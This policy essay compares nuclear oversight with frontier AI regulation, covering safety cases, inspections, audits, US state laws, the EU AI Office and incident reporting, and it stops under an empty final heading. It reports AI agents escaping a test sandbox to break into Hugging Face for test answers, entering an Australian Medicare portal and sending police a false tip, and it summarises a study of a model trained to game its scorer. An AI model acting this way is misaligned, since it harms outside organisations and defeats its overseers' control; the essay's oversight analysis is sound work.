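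A hospital might want a model to read discharge letters and update patients' lists of medicines. The model might omit a drug, copy the wrong dose or confuse two patients. The hospital can run it on 10,000 old letters, count each kind of mistake, ask doctors how serious each would be, and measure how many a pharmacist catches. It would then know how often each mistake occurs and could rank precautions by usefulness. A general assistant can't be tested this way, because there is no complete list of what people will ask it to do. An exam score would not help the hospital much, because it measures the model's ability rather than the chance of harm.

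However, developers release general assistants to hundreds of millions of people, and a strict rule requiring a separate hazard analysis for every use would amount to a ban on them. Analyzing intended uses would also miss some of the worst dangers, such as a terrorist misusing a model or a model escaping from its developer's computers. A regulator that insisted on the traditional method might get excellent analyses of applications such as hospital software but none of the underlying model.

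Buhl and colleagues accept broad, qualitative objectives for early safety cases, such as a claim that the model "does not pose unacceptable risk", and expect more specific and numerical ones as methods improve. Other researchers already ask experts for numerical estimates. In a 2025 pilot study by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, experts used a model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, to estimate how much such abilities would raise the chance of success at particular steps of an attack. Analysts can multiply the resulting probabilities, as in a reactor study.

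Nuclear engineers have used expert estimates too, especially for rare earthquakes. In the 1980s two American groups asked panels of experts about the earthquake risk at the same sites in the eastern United States and got very different answers. In response, the NRC, the Energy Department and the power industry funded detailed rules on how to run such panels, including how to record disagreement. So expert opinion can be a respectable input. But the earthquake experts had geological records going back thousands of years, and a panel on AI has almost no comparable records to correct its estimates.

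The two views are closer than they look. Buhl and colleagues concede that, as models become more capable, developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of general release. When a model has a specific use and could cause severe harm, as in a hospital or a power grid, regulators have little reason to accept less than a proper hazard analysis. For a general release, they will have to work with qualitative arguments for some time, and should prefer a range that reflects the uncertainty to a single precise figure. If experts' estimates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the regulator learns that nobody knows the risk, which is a good reason to demand more safeguards or a narrower release. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that regulators turn the best practices they find in safety cases into definite rules for later models of similar ability, so that they need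 to rely heavily on judgement only for frontier models.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence in the preceding years. The safety case should have identified the danger, since for decades fuel had been able to reach a very hot pipe.

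Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined the safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had presented the work as finished with about 40 per cent of the hazards still "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved it without reading the reports properly, and ministry officials failed to check. Haddon-Cave concluded that most of those involved had treated the case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe.

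AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A company that has released five models without a disaster will tend to believe the sixth is safe, and its staff will be writing the safety case as the launch date approaches. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long objected that safety cases themselves encourage this mistake, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

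A regulator can have a second team, with the same access, write the best case against release, and require the developer to answer it point by point. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and keep them short, written by the people who know the system instead of outside consultants. Length is a danger for AI because a company can attach thousands of pages of test results that no regulator has the staff to read. A 50-page case that states its weakest assumption at the front would be more useful, provided reviewers can ask for the rest and repeat some of the tests.

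The developer also has to be ready to revise the safety case after release. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers track the figures their argument depends on and decide in advance what would make them revise it. Suppose a case depends on the model refusing 99 per cent of requests for help with a weapon, and after a month the company finds from its records that the model refuses only 95 per cent. The argument no longer supports the release, and the company should restrict the model until it has fixed either the safeguard or the case.

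## Checking what developers say: disclosure, audit and inspection

In a safety case, a company describes its tests, its safeguards and the people in charge of them. Someone outside the company has to check that description, because otherwise the regulator has little evidence that it is accurate. Nuclear regulators send inspectors to the plant to check. AI law has so far relied mostly on documents, although the EU can now demand access to a model and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

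### Inspectors at the plant

The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s. They work for the NRC but have an office at the plant. NRC rules require the operator to give them the same immediate access as its regular employees, and forbid its staff from telling others that an inspector has arrived. A resident might read the control room log, sit in on the morning meeting, or watch a technician test a pump and ask why the test took twice as long as last month's. Specialists visit to inspect areas such as fire protection and security.

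Since 2000 the NRC has combined inspectors' findings with the plant's own figures in its Reactor Oversight Process. Operators report fewer than twenty performance indicators every quarter. One is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, and a plant with more than three loses its green rating on that indicator. The NRC also gives inspectors' findings a colour. For many reactor faults, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage.

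| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

A single red finding therefore adds as much risk as the NRC's benchmark allows for the whole plant. The colours determine what the NRC does next. A plant with only green results gets the basic inspections, and one with a white result gets an extra inspection of that problem. Several serious results lead to an inspection by a large team and can lead to a shutdown. Operators know these consequences in advance, which makes it harder for a nervous official to treat one operator leniently.

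The method depends on someone noticing the fault. Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where acid ate through the reactor lid, had good ratings until workers found the hole. Its resident inspectors were allowed to examine the lid, but the indicators gave them no particular reason to.

### How much inspectors miss

Inspection records show only the violations that inspectors found, so a clean report may mean that the plant obeyed the rules or that the inspector missed something. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), the economist Jonathan Feinstein used records of more than 1,000 NRC inspections to estimate separately the chance that a plant broke a rule and the chance that the inspector noticed. He concluded that many violations went undetected and that some inspectors were much better at finding them than others.

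Suppose, for example, that two inspectors each make 100 visits to similar plants, and one reports violations on 40 visits and the other on 20. If the plants are alike, the second inspector is missing at least half of what the first would find. The first may be missing some too, so 40 is a minimum, and any estimate of the true number depends on assumptions about how violations and detection vary. Feinstein's estimates also depend on such assumptions, and his data predate the present oversight process. But any inspectorate, including one for AI, faces the problem of missed violations.

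An AI regulator could estimate how many flaws its inspections miss by sending two teams to examine the same model separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. The teams found 25 between them, leaving about five that neither noticed. If both teams use the same methods, they will tend to miss the same flaws and the true total will be higher, but the regulator will still know more than it would from a single clean report.

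### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure. Each requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
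| Outside audit | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used outsiders | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used outsiders | Required every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for some employees | None in the act | Yes |

California law requires a developer's framework to describe how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, who is in charge, how it protects its models from theft and whether it follows recognised standards, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer must also publish a report on the model and its intended uses. These documents let outsiders compare companies and notice when one drops a promise. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that misdescribes its safeguards breaks the law even if nobody is harmed.

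None of the three laws provides for state inspections of laboratories. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance with SB 53 and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions" rather than proof that a company can carry them out.

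The first version of New York's bill required outside evaluation, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, while Illinois kept its requirement.

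The Illinois audit will be the first compulsory outside check on frontier developers in the United States, but it has two likely limits. A company may release several models between annual audits, so the auditor will have to examine how the company makes decisions as well as its latest model. The audit also checks the company against its own framework, so it cannot make up for weak commitments in that framework.

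Whistleblowers can fill some of the gap, because employees see things that published documents leave out. But California's law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the protection to this group. An engineer on another team who notices that someone has switched off a safeguard would be less certain of protection, although general employment law might help. Contractors, who do a lot of AI testing, have even weaker protection.

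### California's first year

The idea behind SB 53 is "trust but verify", a policy recommended in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Governor Newsom commissioned that report after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined how to put the policy into practice. It gives much the same reason as Amodei for starting with disclosure, which is that disclosure provides legislators with evidence for better rules later.

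They call SB 53 a critical first step and note that New York and Illinois have copied much of it. During the law's first year, they add, AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into other organisations' databases, so risks that had been hypothetical became "serious, documented concerns". California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. It also needs more organisations able to evaluate models, better information on serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research.

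The trust part of the policy is therefore much more developed than the verification part. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agent broke into another company's systems, and SB 53 did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned of it because OpenAI announced it. If the law is meant to generate evidence, missing the year's most important piece is a serious failure, though the legislature can correct it by changing a definition.

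*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, argues that disclosure is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing today's safety methods into statute, but a weaker one against audits, since an auditor can check whether a company did what it said, whatever methods it uses.

In 2026 California passed a new version of SB 813, the bill on private certifiers that had stalled the year before. The state will approve independent verification organisations, which a State Assembly committee analysis describes as "super-auditors" able to judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. Using one is voluntary. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), if someone later sues the company, a court may treat a completed audit as relevant, but the audit does not decide the case.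 This protects companies much less than the immunity Ball proposed, so they have less reason to sign up. A second law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards from 2029, a year after the first audits in Illinois.

Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In September, Newsom ordered officials to consider whether the state should require it, and whether auditors should work inside the companies. The officials concluded that the state should set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Most of this needs new legislation. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally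 apply from 2028.

### The federal effort to displace state law

Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but dropped it. In December that year, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose laws he considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would replace the states' rules.

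By December 2026 Congress had not passed one. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so unless Congress acts, the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Moses counts California's laws among the task force's targets. The threat may still discourage other states, because a legislature has less reason to spend a year on a bill that a court might soon strike down or Congress might override.

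State rules for frontier models differ less than supporters of pre-emption suggest when they say that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty different sets. CSIS found that the state bills mostly require the same things as each other and as international schemes: developers must write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. One document could satisfy most of this in several states. The laws differ more on outside audits, and a federal law modelled on SB 53 would remove the Illinois requirement before the first audit took place. CSIS suggests that Congress instead treat the state laws as trials and adopt what works, which requires leaving them in force long enough to produce results.

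### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The accord sets out four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into other systems.
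2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way. The arrangement makes it harder for one manager to hide bad news, because the auditor can take it directly to the board. Suppose a safety team reports that models under test can reach the internet, and the head of research postpones the fix until after the next launch. Under the accord, the internal checkers and the outside auditor should both notice the delay, and the committee would have to ask about it.

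No law requires any of this, however. The accord is a statement that companies signed, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding", while the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the commitments were voluntary. If a company skipped its audit, its customers or investors might sue it for misleading them, but they would first have to find out. Financial auditing works partly because American law requires public companies to have their accounts audited and to publish the auditor's opinion, and because a public body inspects the auditors.

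Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". INPO's peer pressure on nuclear operators worked partly because the NRC backed it, whereas the AI companies agreed only to meet regularly and develop standards. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as self-regulation. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes that approach but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord does commit six powerful companies to the principle of outside audit, which will make it awkward for them to oppose a law requiring one. In it, the companies also acknowledge that the measures may eventually belong in law.

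### Federal tests with unpublished rules

An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to let the government see powerful models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In August, the administration completed the voluntary testing framework that followed the order, but did not publish it. The tests measure how well a model can hack, not whether it could help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The White House did not disclose what metrics it would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). It also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

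Some of the framework's contents have leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the framework, that it would not apply to models with open weights. These models were less capable than the best American ones, which is a reason to give them lower priority for testing. But a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so testing before release is worth more for an open model than for one that stays on its owner's servers.

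There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, but less reason to keep the rules secret. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the framework and most open-source developers have not, which gives the large companies an advantage. The public also cannot tell whether a model that "passed" met a demanding standard or only took part. Publishing the rules does not ensure that everyone passes, since the NRC publishes its inspection procedures and operators still fail inspections.

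### What the EU's AI Office can demand

Two articles of the EU AI Act give the AI Office a legal right to investigate further. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documents the Act requires it to keep, along with anything else needed to judge compliance. The Commission must state the purpose and legal basis of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. Officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which can help both sides avoid poorly targeted questions.

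Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself when the information from the company is not enough to judge compliance, or when officials want to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through the interface that customers' software uses, or through other technical means, including the source code. Neither article gives officials the right to enter a company's offices, which EU competition officials can do when they suspect a cartel.

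The AI Office soon began to use the first of these powers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the power took effect. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the requests showed that the Office expected providers to have worked out whether their models fell under the rules, prepared the documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models that pose systemic risk were also asked about their duties to assess and reduce it. Mätzler writes that the Office had until then supervised companies very cooperatively.

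Starting with questions to providers suits an office with few evaluators. Officials can check the answers for gaps and contradictions, and save their technical staff for the companies that worry them most. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and information from these channels can contradict a provider's answers. But a company that answers well may never face an evaluation, even if its practice is poor. Evaluating a few companies at random would make it harder for a company to avoid evaluation just by giving good answers.

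### What each method can reveal

Suppose a company states in its framework that models under test cannot reach the internet. An inspector could check this in five ways.

| Method | What it shows best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | What the company has promised, and whether its statements agree | Whether anybody follows them |
| Interviewing staff | Shortcuts, disagreements and unwritten habits | What staff do not know or are afraid to mention |
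| Testing the model through an interface | How the model responds to the tester | Hidden abilities, and everything about the company |
| Examining the model's internals and training data | Knowledge or aims that the model does not display | How the company uses the model |
| Working on site | Records, access rights and daily practice | Whatever the inspector does not think to examine |

The documents would include a policy and perhaps a diagram of the network. An engineer might mention in an interview that the test computers can reach one outside server, which they need to download software. The inspector would learn almost nothing from testing the finished model through an interface, since the claim is about the company's computers. Examining the model's internals might show that it recognises test environments, but not what the test computers are connected to. An inspector on site could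 try the connection, read the logs for the past six months and ask who had approved the exception.

Most outside testing of AI has used the interface, which is cheap and protects the company's secrets. This works for checking claims about how a model answers questions, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that auditors need more. Auditors who have the model's weights can search systematically for inputs that make it misbehave, train it further to bring out abilities that don't appear in normal use, and study its internal workings. The paper also calls for auditors to see training data, code and the results of the company's own tests.

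An experiment at Anthropic supports them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden aim of pleasing the automated system that scored its answers, even when that system was wrong. They then asked four teams to work out what was odd about the model. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model through an interface, failed. The sample was small, with only four teams and one deliberately altered model, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the experiment does not show which mattered more.

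A resident inspector could combine all five methods. Governments would need few inspectors, since two at each of ten companies would be 20 people, a fraction of the number the NRC uses for reactors. Giving them useful access would be harder, because walking around an AI company's office reveals much less than walking around a reactor. They would need an account that can read the company's code, test results, internal messages about safety and records of what its models have done. In keeping with the NRC's rule against announcing inspectors, the company should not be able to tell which records an inspector has opened, or at least should not warn the people concerned.

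AI companies also have no equivalent of the NRC's coloured ratings. A count of unplanned shutdowns is useful because engineers know from decades of experience what a bad number means. An AI regulator could start collecting figures now, such as how often monitoring catches a model doing something forbidden, how long staff take to respond and how many safety tests the company finishes before launch. For the first few years it should use them to decide where to look, not to grade companies. A rise in recorded misbehaviour could mean that the models have got worse or that the monitoring has improved, and a company that expects to be punished for a high number has a reason to monitor less.

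### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence of what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with several hundred factories. Half kept hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, had other people repeat some of the measurements and later rewarded accuracy.

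Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much each one helped. It is also easier to re-measure smoke than a model's willingness to deceive. But all of the changes would work for AI. A state could collect the fees, choose each company's auditor and pay a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. This would help Illinois more than a long list of professional standards.

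AI auditors depend on companies for access as well as money, so they have the same incentive as AISI to keep criticism mild. A legal right of access would remove much of that incentive. Auditors should also not sell advice to the companies they examine, since they would then be reviewing their own work. After the Enron scandal, Congress banned accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

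The shortage of experts makes complete separation unrealistic. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one of its authors had moved to the California office that receives reports under SB 53, another had moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, had joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the field is, even if none of these people was biased. Reports should at least disclose such moves, as *Trust but Verify* does. California's register of auditors could add a channel for reporting misconduct, which an earlier version of AB 1405 included, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

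### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to keep some details from the public, such as training methods that competitors could copy or details of safeguards that would help people get past them. California lets developers black out parts of their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed, give a reason and keep the complete text for five years. However, the company initially decides what to remove, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did so to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment.

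A company that wants the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to keep part of an application confidential gives the agency the complete document, a public version with the secrets removed and a sworn statement of why they need protection. The NRC then decides whether to grant the request. It also withholds from the public the details of security weaknesses that inspectors find at plants. An AI regulator could copy both practices with little change, and officials could check the full version even when the public could not.

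Access to a model's weights carries a bigger risk, because a thief who copied them from an auditor would have the whole model. The auditor should therefore work on the company's secured computers, with permission to run experiments but not to take the weights away. The company would then be supplying the equipment used to check it, so the auditor needs to confirm that the model on those computers is the one in use. One way is to calculate a short digital fingerprint of the weights file, which changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with fingerprints taken unannounced from the machines that serve customers.

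Spies would target inspectors with this much access, and competitors would try to hire them. Background checks, records of every file they open and criminal penalties for leaks would reduce the danger, as they do for people who guard nuclear material. Companies already let hundreds of their own researchers work with their models, so a few vetted inspectors would add little to the risk. Security concerns therefore justify controlling how inspectors work but are a poor reason to keep them out.

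## Reporting and investigating incidents

Even a resident inspector misses most of what happens at a plant, so regulators also require operators to report what goes wrong, including many faults that hurt nobody. AI laws now impose similar duties, but three incidents in the summer of 2026 exposed large gaps in them.

### What a nuclear operator must report

Under long-standing NRC rules, a plant that declares an emergency must tell the agency within an hour. It has four or eight hours to report lesser events. The limit is eight hours for a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working, and normally four for an unplanned automatic shutdown. Plants call an operations centre that the NRC staffs day and night. For most serious faults, the operator must also file a written report within 60 days, explaining the cause, how staff discovered the fault, what the operator is doing to prevent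 another, and whether anything similar has happened at the plant before. The NRC publishes these reports, and American plants file a few hundred a year.

Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to tell the public how serious an event was. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Ratings depend on harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and loss of defence in depth, so an event can reach level 3 even if no radiation escapes. The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002 was a level 3, Three Mile Island was a 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were 7s. Each country rates its own events and may start too low, as Japan did with Fukushima, which it took a month to raise from 4 to 7.

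Reports are most useful when they change what other plants do. Within two weeks of the discovery at Davis-Besse, the NRC required every operator of a similar reactor to report on the condition of its lid. In 2003 it ordered regular inspections, and many owners replaced their lids.

### A warning before Three Mile Island

An incident at Davis-Besse 25 years earlier had been an even more important warning. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open and cooling water escaped. A misleading gauge reading made the operators think the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they realised what had happened and blocked the leak. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the core survived. Analysts working for the NRC later estimated that such an event had about a 7 per cent chance of damaging the core.

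Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. He wanted the company to send operators new instructions, but colleagues had questions about his proposal and nobody sent the instructions. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent more than a year trying to interest his superiors in events at Davis-Besse before he took his concerns to two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979.

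Six days later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor and was running at nearly full power. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators at Davis-Besse had, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it reported that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human error. But it traced the operators' mistakes to poor training, confusing procedures and a control room where more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry had concentrated on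 large pipe breaks and neglected smaller failures, which were more likely. They also had no systematic way of learning from experience at other plants. In response, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and the NRC set up an office to analyse operating data. The office's first director, Carlyle Michelson, had warned about small leaks before the accident.

### What AI laws count as an incident

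| | US reactors | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Emergencies, unplanned shutdowns and faults that could disable safety systems | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some deception by a model | The same as California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights |
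| Deadline | One to eight hours, then 60 days for a written report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives the report | The NRC | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Most reports | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 | A yearly report by the office | No routine publication |

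According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company may have to investigate for weeks before it knows whether all these conditions apply, although the purpose of a report is to start the investigation. The report needs to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

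California also lets members of the public report incidents, according to the legislature's digest of *SB 53*, so a victim can report one if the developer does not. On cybersecurity, the EU's Code of Practice requires more than the state laws do. A company has five days to report a serious breach involving its model and must later provide a fuller account.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day,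 and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this is because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That overstates the exemption. Arnold and Llerena point out that the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exemption may not apply. They think the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is harder to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

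Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog (Yicai, 2026). The Act's reporting duty had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. It is also unclear whether the duty covered this case. It applies to models on the European market, and an internal research model was mainly responsible for the incident, although OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. If the duty did apply, OpenAI could have met the five-day deadline by sending the AI Office its findings on the day it published them.

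### The Australian portal and the Philadelphia tip

The other two incidents took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. According to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), the agents did not reach individuals' medical records. OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review earlier activity. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

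The agency that ran the Medicare portal read the email on 11 September, told Australia's cyber intelligence service four days later, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026)). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but conceded it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

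Australia had no AI reporting law, and the breach did not cause the kind of harm that California's law mostly requires. If a law like New York's had covered it, the report would have been due in August, because the deadline runs from discovery. Such a deadline would not have shortened the two months in which OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. To shorten that delay, a regulator would need to set standards for how closely companies monitor their agents. It would also need a staffed contact point, like the NRC's operations centre, to pass warnings to victims. None of the AI rules in the table expressly requires a developer to warn the owner of a system that its model has entered.

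In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked it as spam, and investigators never received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

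The tip caused no injury, so California's law would not have required a report. If it had, a report after nine days would have met California's deadline but missed New York's. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic also notified the other government agencies whose websites its models had misused and briefed the White House, but did not name the agencies publicly, partly because some of those affected had asked it not to.

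### Near misses

OpenAI had a warning similar to the one in 1977. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and made repairs, but the people in charge did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. Testing resumed, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

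A duty to report the May events might have helped, mainly by making someone at OpenAI write down what had happened and ask whether it had happened before. A regulator could also have warned other developers. The Hugging Face announcement had a similar effect, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents in the following weeks. The nuclear industry would grade the May events as a loss of defence in depth. The American AI laws mostly use harm as the only criterion, whereas the nuclear scale has three.

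Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or show that safeguards failed. They want a regulator with the power to adjust the list as some kinds of event become familiar. That power matters because AI agents could generate far more near misses than reactors do. If a company runs 10 million tests a month and an agent breaks a restriction in one of every 10,000, the company would have to file 1,000 reports a month. A regulator could ask for monthly totals of minor cases and prompt notice whenever an agent gets outside the company's systems.

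OpenAI now wants California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, but a test model breaking into another company is very different from an ordinary security incident.

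### Protecting people who speak up

Managers may decide that an event does not need reporting, and employees who disagree need a safe way to go to the regulator. Since 1978, American law has protected nuclear workers who do this, but legal protection is not always enough. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the company that owned the Millstone plant in Connecticut, objected to how the plant handled spent fuel during refuelling. He struggled for years to get the company and the NRC to act, and *Time* magazine put him on its cover in March 1996. The NRC then required the company to get NRC approval before restarting Millstone's three reactors, and ordered it to hire outsiders to oversee how it treated employees who raised safety concerns.

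California's narrow whistleblower protection might not have covered all the engineers who saw the agents misbehaving in May. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Protecting anyone who works on a model, including contractors, would be simpler, because nobody should have to check whether their job is covered before reporting a danger.

### An independent investigator

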